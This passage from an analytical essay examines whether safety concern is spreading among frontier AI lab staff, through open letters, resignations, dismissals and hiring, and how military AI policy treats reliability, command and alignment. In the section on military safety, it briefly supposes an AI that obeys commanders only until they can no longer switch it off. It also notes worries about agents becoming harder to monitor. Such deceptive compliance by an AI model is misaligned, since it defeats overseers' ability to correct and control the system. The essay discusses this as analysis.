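The NLP survey shows a clear gap between what researchers say they want and what they do. In it, 82% of respondents wanted more work that drew on neighbouring sciences, yet researchers were not already doing it. Michael and colleagues suggested that few might know how to get useful results that way. The same may be true of alignment, which most of AI Impacts' respondents in 2023 thought harder than other problems in AI. Researchers also need an employer or funder who will pay for the work. Far more of Gates's interviewees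 said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs than said they had done anything new in their work.

A high share of safety work would not prove concern either. A model that reliably does what its users intend is safer and easier to sell, so a company could count the same engineer's salary as safety research or as product development. A count of safety papers also depends on whether it includes work on privacy and fairness.

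A laboratory's commitment to safety can also look very different depending on whether it is measured by staff or by spending. A laboratory might have 300 researchers who cost $1 million each per year, 100 of whom work on safety, and spend another $1.7 billion a year on computing, all of it to train new models. Safety would then employ a third of the researchers but receive 5% of the $2 billion budget. A spokesperson could quote the first figure and a critic the second. Both figures are better measures of how much safety work gets done than of how worried the staff are.

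### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The total passed 1,200 within a day, was 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison described the letter, and had reached roughly 1,400 by September.

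The share of eligible staff who signed depends on whom one counts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each employ thousands of people, and Meta employees signed too. On the rough assumption that between 10,000 and 20,000 people worked on AI at these companies, 1,400 signatures would represent 7% to 14% of them. The share would fall below 1% if one counted everyone at Google and Meta, most of whom do not work on frontier models.

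People who did not sign the letter may have disagreed with it, missed it, disliked petitions or worried about speaking publicly on company matters, so the share who signed is a poor estimate of the share who are concerned.

The letter was also easy to support. It asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask any company to slow down now, and it committed the signatories to nothing. Someone who thought the risk was small could still sign it as a precaution.

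Signing the letter also required little courage, because employees who agreed with it were agreeing with their bosses. Fortune (2026) lists among the signatories Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an OpenAI statement that AI might one day speed up frontier development so much that the world would need to pace it.

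An act is strong evidence of concern if concerned people are much more likely to do it than unconcerned people. Suppose half of a company's staff are seriously concerned. If concerned employees are twice as likely as the others to sign a statement, two thirds of the signatories are concerned, not much more than in the company as a whole. If they are ten times as likely to resign and give up valuable shares, about 91% of those who do so are concerned. These ratios are invented, but they show why a resignation like Coxon's can be better evidence of a person's belief than a signature, though it isn't evidence of how many others share that belief.

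The letter is better evidence of a change in what people can say at work. In 2022 a researcher could embarrass colleagues by mentioning AGI safety over lunch. Four years later, more than a thousand employees of the companies building the most advanced AI told the US government, under their employers' names, that it might one day have to slow those companies down.

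## Whether safety-minded researchers are leaving, and how that changes who remains

A safety researcher who resigns from OpenAI may take a similar job at Anthropic, move to a university, or leave AI, and the headline would probably be the same in each case. If she goes to Anthropic, the frontier laboratories together have as many safety researchers as before. If she moves to a university, they have one fewer, but she still works on the problem. Only if she leaves AI does the field lose her as well.

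A researcher who leaves may have resigned in protest, lost her job, or found a better-paid one closer to her parents. A count of departures includes all three cases, but only the protest suggests that safety-minded researchers are more likely than others to leave.

### OpenAI's losses in 2024

Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they felt that OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. They kept building frontier models after they left, and five years later their company had more than 5,000 staff.

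The best-known wave of exits came in 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counts eight people known for their concern about safety who left OpenAI between February and May. Two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had co-led Superalignment, a team working on how to control AI smarter than people. OpenAI closed the team the week they resigned. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left because he no longer believed that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI.

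Not all eight exits were protests like these. OpenAI reportedly dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, and Transformer gives no reasons for several of the others.

In August 2024 Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that about half of the company's AGI safety staff had gone, leaving roughly 16 of 30. His estimate depends on whom he counted as AGI safety staff. A smaller count by Transformer also suggests heavy losses. Ten people, excluding administrators and press officers, had contributed to a Superalignment grants announcement in December 2023, and only three of them still worked at OpenAI five months later.

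Several of the best-known safety-minded researchers to leave OpenAI went to other companies that develop advanced AI. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a company to build superintelligence. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* describes two later exits. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and moved the following February to Thinking Machines, a start-up run by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Lilian Weng, a safety lead, left in November 2024 and joined the same start-up. Counting departures from OpenAI therefore overstates how many such researchers these companies have lost as a group.

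Safety teams can also lose people who stay at the company and so don't appear in a count of resignations. OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in December 2023 to track catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. In July 2024 it moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the post in spring 2025 and became what he called an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI did not announce either change.

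An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, under a central safety committee. Outsiders can't easily judge whether this made OpenAI less safe. Engineers who work alongside the product developers may notice problems sooner than a separate team would, but they have no leader of their own to argue for a delay.

### Resignations in 2026

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that researchers responsible for safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly left their jobs in the same week in February. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, warned that the world was in peril and said he hoped to study poetry. His exit took a safety researcher out of AI, at least for a time. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI as an ethical protest against its decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. Her exit is weak evidence about the friendliness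 problem, because advertising has little to do with whether people can control a highly capable AI.

David Robinson, whose resignation from OpenAI became public in early October, had worked there for three and a half years and, by his own account, led the writing of the safety reports for its major launches. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) summarises his essay in The Atlantic. Robinson wrote that OpenAI proceeds by trial and error, improving its guardrails after it finds a problem. He argued that this method guarantees periodic failures, and that they grow as the systems become more capable.

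According to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, Robinson thought he could have stayed and fought for changes in staffing and culture, but he and his colleagues were so busy with current projects that they had very little time for anything larger. He concluded that safety also needed pressure from outside the companies.

Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic around the end of August 2026, partly because of growing doubt that the world was better off with the company in it. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), written three months later, explains the decision. According to the letter, Zarkesh joined in October 2024 to train models to use computers and later led a team that built research infrastructure. People who train models may be as worried as those who test them for dangers, but a count of departures from safety teams would omit both Zarkesh and Jacob Coxon,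 who resigned in September, because neither worked on safety.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* names them as Tomek Korbak, who worked on safety, and Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on alignment. OpenAI accused them, among other things, of passing material to an outside safety organisation.

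Korbak disputed this in posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He said OpenAI had told him orally that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR had investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation, so talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied leaking its intellectual property.

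The three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees on 8 October. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they claimed to have coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They also denied being the source of a news article about new OpenAI models that would be harder to monitor.

OpenAI replied the next day with a statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that referred to a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it agreed with the three on the need to keep frontier models open to monitoring. It gave no more detail about what they had done, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI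 risks* (2026).

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI has published no evidence, and Korbak says the company gave him nothing in writing. But the three wanted to keep working there, so they clearly did not resign on principle. Korbak also says a security guard walked him to the door, which does not usually happen in ordinary turnover.

The greatest effect may be on the colleagues who stayed. Wang wrote that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". If her former colleagues believe that, OpenAI could hear fewer warnings even if every worried employee stays.

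### What the news exaggerates and what it misses

Two Russian newspapers overstated Robinson's job when they reported that he had left OpenAI. Vedomosti's *Руководитель направления по безопасности OpenAI ушел в отставку* (2026) correctly describes him in its first sentence as head of transparency for safety systems, but its headline makes him a head of safety. Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* calls him head of the safety department. Russian readers could easily conclude that OpenAI had lost the person in charge of making its models safe, but Robinson was in charge of explaining to the public how safe they were.

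One departure can also produce many stories. Business Insider and TechCrunch covered Robinson's, and outlets in several languages repeated their reports. Someone who sees five headlines about the same departure may remember five resignations. Robinson had hired a public relations firm to handle the attention, though he stressed that the decision to speak was his own. Newspapers rarely report that a safety researcher has started a new job, and their stories about exits seldom say how many people stayed. Without that number, readers can't tell how large a share left. Eight departures would be more than a quarter of a team of 30 but less than 1% of a company of 1,000.

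The press also misses people who leave quietly. Zarkesh's reasons stayed private for three months. Transformer learned from LinkedIn when the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe had left OpenAI, and Candela announced his move to healthcare there several weeks after it happened. People who leave can also have a financial reason to stay silent. Kokotajlo said he had given up equity so that he could criticise OpenAI, and few people would do that just to explain why they had changed jobs.

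News reports therefore probably overstate the importance of the typical exit and undercount the total number of exits. They are good evidence of why particular people left, but they cannot establish the rate at which researchers leave.

### Who has arrived

The number of people working on AI safety has grown even as some of the best-known have changed employers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, and about 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The same author estimated 300 and 100 for 2022.

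The author listed the organisations in the field and guessed the size of each from its website, its staff's LinkedIn profiles and its publications. On these guesses, Anthropic had 40 technical safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta five. Together they made up about 15% of the total. One reader believed that DeepMind had more than 40, and another was surprised that the figures for Anthropic and DeepMind were so low. The author accepted that the method could miss many employees who spend only part of their time on safety.

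Another reader noticed that the author kept revising the figures for past years upwards, and suggested that the true number might be 50–100% higher than the latest count. That would mean 900 to 1,200 technical researchers, and that some of the recorded growth since 2022 came from finding people who were already in the field.

The number of safety researchers may be growing, but more slowly than the number of capabilities researchers. In one model, technical safety staff grow by 21% a year, while a reader of that model put the growth of capabilities research at 30–40%. Over three years, a workforce grows by 77% at 21% a year and by 146% at 35%, the middle of the reader's range. At those rates, the number of safety researchers per capabilities researcher would fall by more than a quarter.

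Many more people want to enter the field than its training programmes can take. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers. Its recruitment post, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, reports that it had 446 fellows over the previous four years and that about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. If that share applies to all 446, it would be about 350 people, but MATS has an interest in advertising a high figure.

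MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 and received 123 responses. It warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply. The results are also inconsistent. One table puts 83–100% of each cohort at AI safety organisations and 50–100% at frontier laboratories, but the accompanying summary gives 50–80% or more for safety organisations. The survey therefore cannot show how many alumni the frontier laboratories have hired.

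Some people trained in safety end up making AI more powerful. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, based on an earlier survey, lists three alumni working on capabilities, two of them on pretraining at Anthropic. One described the job as "alignment and pretraining", which shows that it can be hard to classify someone as a safety or capabilities researcher. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic also recently reassigned a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. This raises the number of safety researchers without anyone being hired or changing their mind about the danger.

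Retention is harder to measure than recruitment. Zarkesh writes that not many people leave Anthropic, but gives no figures. The company is also so new and has grown so fast that few of its staff have had much time to leave. Sukheja, in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*, reports that it had about 1,000 employees in November 2024 and around 5,300 when it filed to sell shares in October 2026, so at least 81% of them had been there for less than two years. At OpenAI, Robinson called himself one of the longest-serving employees after three and a half years, which could be due to high turnover or fast hiring.

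A fair comparison would count how many of the people each laboratory hired in the same year were still there two years later. Even this would not show whether employees worried about safety had left faster than the rest.

### How departures change the share of concerned staff

Departures make a workforce less concerned only if concerned people leave at a higher rate than the others. Suppose that a share f of the staff is concerned, and that in one year the concerned leave at rate a and the unconcerned at rate b. The new share of concerned staff is:

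f(1 − a) ÷ [f(1 − a) + (1 − f)(1 − b)]

A company with 1,000 employees, of whom 400 are concerned, has an f of 0.4. If 30% of the concerned and 10% of the others leave in a year, 280 concerned and 540 unconcerned employees remain, and the concerned share falls from 40% to about 34%. If employees left at the same rates for three years in total and the company hired nobody, the share would fall to about 24%.

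If 30% of both concerned and unconcerned researchers left, the concerned share would stay at 40%, however many people resigned. News stories about safety researchers give some idea of how many concerned people leave, but they contain little about unconcerned people, who rarely explain their departures in public. Without knowing the rate at which unconcerned researchers leave, nobody can tell whether the concerned share rose or fell.

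Companies also replace the people they lose. If a company hires h people and a share g of them are concerned, then:

new share = (concerned staff who remain + g × h) ÷ (all staff who remain + h)

If the company in the example replaces all 180 people it lost and 20% of the recruits are concerned, the concerned share drops a little further, to about 32%. The share would return to 40% only if two thirds of the recruits were concerned.

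Hiring matters much more in a company that grows as fast as Anthropic did. Suppose the same company grows to 5,300 people after the same departures. The table compares the result with the same growth and no departures.

| Share of recruits who are concerned | Concerned share after departures and hiring | Concerned share if nobody had left |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 16% |
| 20% | 22% | 24% |
| 40% | 39% | 40% |

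In the middle row, hiring alone lowers the concerned share from 40% to 24%, and departures lower it by only another two percentage points. In a company like this, hiring largely determines what the staff believe, even though resignations attract more attention.

Nobody has published real values of f, a, b or g for any frontier laboratory. Anthropic tries to keep g high. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* relays a report that interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Candidates can probably tell which answer the interviewers want. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to preserve its safety culture as it grew. Rapid hiring would explain that at least as well as departures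 would.

The sale of Anthropic's shares in November 2026 may change how often people leave. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly worried that large payouts would make it harder to keep employees committed to the mission. A newly rich engineer might resign to work on safety without a salary, or might spend the money on leisure. Staff can sell their shares only in stages, so few would have made that choice by December.

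The formula also gives every employee equal weight, although some have far more influence than others. Suppose a company of 1,500 people, 600 of them concerned, loses 14 members of its 30-person safety team. The share of concerned employees falls only from 40% to 39.4%, but the company has lost nearly half of its safety team. If it replaces them with concerned new graduates, the share recovers at once, but the team may need years to regain the lost experience and the standing to tell an executive to delay a launch.

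### Whether a careful researcher should stay

The LessWrong commenter who in 2012 wanted programmers to refuse unsafe AGI work was asking careful people to stay out. Nate Soares of MIRI later asked AI researchers to stop advancing capabilities. *Devil's Advocate*, a LessWrong post written partly in reply to him, considers what might happen if only conscientious researchers complied. In a field with few qualified people, their refusal would slow progress, and might stop it if too few remained. But in a field that already has enough people to keep going, the main result would be adverse selection, with the work left to less conscientious researchers.

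The post's author believed AI had passed that point, and that thoughtful people should therefore join the strongest teams at companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, where they could be "a voice of reason in the room".

Refusals can also delay the laboratories. That delay may be worth more than the caution the laboratories lose if safety researchers elsewhere use the extra months to solve an important problem, but it is worth much less if a rival uses them to catch up.

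A reader of *Devil's Advocate* replied that telling conscientious people to stay away from AI companies does not increase the danger, because careful staff change nothing there. The reader argued that being thoughtful only makes people less willing to build AI, not better at aligning it, and that people who will not build AI cannot keep a job at a company that exists to build it.

This goes too far, because employees decide more than whether to build a model. They also decide whether to report a strange test result, how long to spend checking it, and how much to show an outside investigator. METR's investigation revealed the scale of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was its main technical contact inside OpenAI. METR might have learned less from a less willing contact. But OpenAI dismissed him about five weeks after METR published its report, which suggests that careful employees have influence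 only as long as managers allow it. Robinson's experience also partly supports the reader's view, since he wanted to change OpenAI's culture but could not find the time.

*Devil's Advocate* traces the disagreement to how likely a company is to succeed at safety and whether its staff can affect that. If the company is certain to fail whatever they do, careful people should spend their time elsewhere. If it has a good chance of succeeding and small improvements could make the difference, they should stay. *Devil's Advocate* takes Soares to believe that failure is certain, which would make his advice sensible on his own assumptions.

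Some people go further and argue that safety work inside a frontier laboratory does harm. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Anthropic is the laboratory best known for its safety research, but there are at least two ways this could happen.

First, a respected safety team can help a company recruit the engineers who build its next model, even if the team never works on that model. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recruited thousands of people, and that many of them joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Some of them presumably work on capabilities.

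Zarkesh describes the other way, which begins with the distrust of rivals that Coxon also reported. Employees who share that distrust see it as altruistic to keep Anthropic ahead and to weaken a safety rule that would slow it down. Zarkesh says that Anthropic at first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh believes that the company greatly accelerated the race, partly through pressure on OpenAI and Google, and that its distrust of competitors made cooperation harder.

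Anthropic defends itself by arguing that safety-minded competitors improve the whole industry. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety". Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He claims that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with letting in outside evaluators and delaying its next large training run. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* describes a wider version of this dispute, between people who want to persuade developers to stop advancing capabilities and people who want the most responsible developers to stay ahead.

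Anthropic's history offers support both to people who think safety-minded researchers should leave and to people who think they should stay. Its founders left OpenAI over safety and set an example that other companies partly followed, but they also gave OpenAI a powerful competitor. Nobody can observe what would have happened if they had stayed, so neither side can prove its case.

The effect of one researcher's departure depends largely on who takes the job next. If an alignment researcher resigns and an equally able, equally worried person replaces her within a month, her exit makes little difference, whether her work was helping or doing harm. MATS receives about 18 applicants for every offer it makes, so a laboratory can probably fill a junior safety post quickly. Someone like Leike would be harder to replace, so a senior researcher's decision to stay or leave matters more.

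Staying may also change a researcher's views. Zarkesh had doubts about Anthropic while working there, but saw the full extent of "my own motivated reasoning" only after leaving. Someone who joins to be a voice of reason works every day with intelligent, well-meaning colleagues who have strong reasons to think their work is good, and may come to agree with them. The composition formula leaves this out because it treats each person as permanently concerned or unconcerned.

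Resignations can also influence a company. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that staff have achieved a good deal by objecting loudly and sometimes quitting in public, because companies fear that employees will decide they are working for "the bad guys". That fear would weaken if replacements were easy to find. Employees can threaten to resign more than once, but they lose that leverage when they leave, so this pressure depends on some worried people staying.

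### The whistleblower pledge

*Snowdenizing UFAI*, a 2013 LessWrong post, proposed a way for careful researchers to restrain a dangerous project from within. The title refers to unfriendly AI (UFAI) and to Edward Snowden, who had just exposed secret American surveillance programmes. The author feared that the US defence and intelligence agencies would build AGI in secret, as the US had built the atomic bomb. Under the proposal, researchers would promise "to fight unsafe AGI development in whatever way I can", through internal channels, with outside allies or by warning the public.

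The argument depended less on actual leaks than on the fear of them. Managers who suspected that their best scientists might talk would add security checks and turn away good candidates, which would slow the project. One example given was that after Snowden's leaks, intelligence agencies began to require two people to be present when anyone opened sensitive files.

One reader predicted that the pledge would backfire. Some researchers would never sign it, and the government would prefer to hire them, or signatories who credibly promised to break it for national security. The pledge would therefore first reduce the share of people in the project who cared about friendliness at all. Another reader expected such organisations to be the pledge's strongest supporters, because it would give them a list of likely whistleblowers.

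The objection is that the pledge causes adverse selection in hiring, and the effect could be strong. Suppose 40 of 100 qualified researchers are concerned, and 20 of those 40 sign the pledge while nobody else does. The government can then choose from the other 80, of whom 20 are concerned. If it hires at random from that group, 25% of the project's researchers will be concerned, compared with 40% without the pledge. The project will also have lost a fifth of its possible recruits, which may slow it a little.

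If almost everyone signs, including 38 of the 40 concerned researchers and 54 of the 60 others, the concerned again make up 25% of those who have not signed, but that group has only eight people, too few to staff a large project. The reader who made the objection accepted that a nearly universal pledge might work, but saw no way of getting one. The author answered that the AGI community was still tiny and that norms established early might last as it grew.

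Other readers doubted that managers had much to fear. One cited a figure of 5 million Americans with high security clearance and guessed that ten or twenty of them had leaked secrets on ethical grounds in two decades. The author replied that a reasonable chance of one leak was enough to make project leaders nervous. Another reader warned that exposure might lead a government to speed up the project and hide it better. Leakers would also endanger careful projects with good reasons for secrecy, and Yudkowsky had suggested that MIRI keep its own AGI designs secret. One reader compared the pledge to promises of sexual abstinence, which people break because they do not know their future selves well enough.

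A reader who did not expect ever to have the skills to build AGI suggested a different promise. People outside the field would pledge money to any researcher who suffered a great personal loss for exposing the dangers of AGI development. Recruiters can turn away researchers who have signed a pledge, but they could not screen out researchers this way under the reader's proposal, because researchers would not have to declare anything in advance.

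## What militaries know about the problem

*Snowdenizing UFAI* supports its whistleblower pledge with a quotation from Chalmers's (2010) paper on the intelligence explosion, which describes a discussion he had with cadets and staff at West Point. They considered whether the US military or another branch of government might try to prevent advanced AI because of the risks. In the quoted passage, "the consensus was that they would not", since prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Someone who heard Chalmers speak about the discussion remembered the choice as one between an American singularity and a Chinese one.

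Chalmers had just explained the problem to the people in that room, so they had all heard of it. His account mentions nobody who called the risk imaginary, but it doesn't show how many believed it was real. The audience predicted what their government would do, and an officer could make that prediction whether he thought the risk was large or negligible.

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, raised a related worry with defence planners in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for a Washington think tank. He argued that a lead in technology does not by itself make a country secure, because complex systems can escape the control of the people who field them, and an accident in a rival's armed forces or laboratories can hurt everyone. His examples included AI and engineered organisms. He was mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen interactions, and less with an AI that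 has goals of its own.

### Reliable, under command, or good

When a military calls an AI system safe, it may mean that the system is reliable and does its task without failing. It may also mean that the system stays under command, so that the right people can direct, watch and stop it. Or it may mean that the system's own goals are good, which is what Yudkowsky meant by "friendly".

Suppose an air force buys an AI to plan strikes. The system is reliable if it recognises a radar station in fog as well as it did in tests. It is under command if it drops a strike as soon as a colonel cancels it. An AI could meet both conditions and still carry out a massacre when a general ordered one. It could also obey the colonel only because it expected him to switch it off otherwise, and stop obeying once he no longer could. A friendly AI might refuse the general's order, and the air force would probably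 record the refusal as a failure of control.

### What the American rules cover

The US Department of Defense's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that weapons be rigorously tested and that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, so it deals with reliability and command. Its scope is open to dispute. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and wants the department to update its definitions.

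In February 2020 the department also adopted five ethical principles for AI. One is that systems should be "governable", so that people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This principle comes closest to the friendliness problem, but it helps only if the off switch works, which Omohundro's argument gives reason to doubt.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, is more exact. It defines reliability as the ability to perform as required without failure, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It adds steerability, the ability to influence a system's inner workings so that it pursues chosen objectives.

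Steerability is very close to alignment as the term is used today, because neither specifies whose goals the system pursues. Trump told agencies to prioritize research on steerability, so the US government has ordered work on a large part of the alignment problem under another name. But the memorandum relies on the law, the Constitution and the chain of command to keep the objectives acceptable, and does not require them to be good for humanity.

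Trump applies his idea of command to suppliers too. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable an AI system that soldiers depend on, or materially change it without federal approval. The rule protects an army from a supplier that withdraws its product during a war. It would also stop a developer from switching off a fielded model on its own, even if it had found a dangerous flaw in the model.

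Published reactions to the memorandum dealt mostly with other matters. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from cautious governance in the Biden-era memorandum to speed of adoption in the one that replaced it. EPIC, a civil-liberties group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

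Military AI may also become harder to keep under human command. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the department revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The new doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas a person initiates them now, and says future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It describes "serious moral and legal dilemmas" in relying on AI alone and calls for ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

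A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both accounts can be true, since the official described the present and the doctrine is about the future. The difference matters for control because a person who only monitors a system has to notice a mistake and react before the system acts on it.

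### "Imperfect alignment"

Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, sent senior leaders an AI strategy memorandum on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). Under the heading "Speed Wins", he told them to recognise that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

He did not define alignment. The usual reading is that Hegseth meant the alignment of AI systems. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* takes it that way, and reports that the US Navy has adopted the same trade-off in its own AI strategy. But elsewhere in the memorandum he used "aligned" and "aligns" for ordinary agreement between policies, so the sentence could mean that the department should not wait until all its offices agree. If he meant AI systems, he or his drafters knew that AI models can be misaligned and decided that delay was worse. The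 sentence doesn't show whether they were thinking of a chatbot that ignores instructions or of an AI that escapes control.

Hegseth did not assign anyone to measure or improve alignment. He ordered monthly reports on the speed of deployment, and wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He told officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. His passage on "responsible AI" is about ideological bias in models and suppliers' limits on lawful military uses. Contract talks with Anthropic broke down over limits of this kind.

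A critic quoted in Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the Pentagon measures success by how fast it adopts technology rather than by reliability or performance. The criticism is largely fair, though Hegseth also asked for measures of how each system affects its mission.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that an unproven story of an arms race and speculative fears about extinction help justify military AI that falls short of the standards long applied to nuclear systems. In the January memorandum, Hegseth repeatedly called military AI a race but never mentioned extinction, so the memorandum supports only the part of the argument about an arms race.

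| Document | Reliability | Staying under command | Good goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Rigorous testing | Human judgement over the use of force | Not covered |
| AI principles of 2020 | A principle of its own | People can deactivate a system | Not covered |
| January memorandum, 2026 | Testing listed among possible obstacles | No supplier limits on lawful use | "Imperfect alignment", undefined |
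| White House memorandum, June 2026 | Defined and required | Controllability and steerability, both defined and required | Left to the law and the chain of command |

### Orders and deadlines

The two 2026 memorandums contain dozens of instructions. The table lists those most relevant to safety or to what military staff know about AI.

| Task | Who must do it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | 8 July 2026 |
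| Update Directive 3000.09 | Defense secretary | 3 September 2026 |
| Create a course on using AI and on its capabilities and limits | Defense secretary and director of national intelligence | 3 October 2026 |
| Submit standard methods for testing AI | Defense secretary and director of national intelligence | 3 October 2026 |

It is unclear whether the department updated the directive on time. Outsiders will find it hard to check compliance with some of the other orders, because the testing methods may stay classified. Adoption is easier to track. The Decoder reports that GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform, grew from 80,000 daily users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, about half of the department's three million staff.

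The department was also still creating new organisations at the end of the year. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on guidance issued two months after Hegseth proposed a command for autonomous warfare.

Congress dealt with AGI more directly in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which told the department to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee. The committee must study systems more advanced than any in existence, including AGI, and report by the end of January 2027. The act also provides for a standard framework for assessing AI models. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, see both provisions as part of the same push for faster adoption. But the committee's work on AGI at least gives some senior officials a reason to learn about the alignment problem.

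### Britain, NATO and China

America's allies have published principles that look much like its own. NATO adopted six in its AI strategy of October 2021, including reliability and governability, which again means that people can deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The British Ministry of Defence followed in June 2022 with principles that include reliability and human responsibility. Neither set addresses whether a system's own goals are good.

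The British government nevertheless wrote in its civilian National AI Strategy of September 2021 that it took the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI seriously. So a military's principles can omit a problem that its government knows about.

In December 2021, China submitted a position paper on military AI to a United Nations weapons conference, asking states to keep weapons under human control. Diplomats wrote it for foreign readers, so it is poor evidence of what Chinese officers know. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a review of the Chinese military's procurement documents that found a sustained interest in detecting American naval and space assets. Such documents reflect more closely what officers want, but a military has little reason to mention doubts about the goals of future AI when it orders a sensor.

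### A survey of 111 professionals

The *AI Risk Barometer* is a project by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, to find out how national security professionals see advanced AI. There was little earlier research on the subject. IST named the project in honour of Arthur Compton, the physicist who in 1942 had to judge the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

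Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sent 350 invitations through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. IST offered participants $150 each, and 111 people completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government. Nearly half of that group, or about 45 people, had served in the Department of Defense, but the results for serving officers do not appear separately.

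The sample was unusually well informed, since 85% of respondents dealt with AI risks or opportunities in their jobs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that it may overrepresent people who already consider AI an important issue. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, has also taken a position on AI risk. It hosts a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

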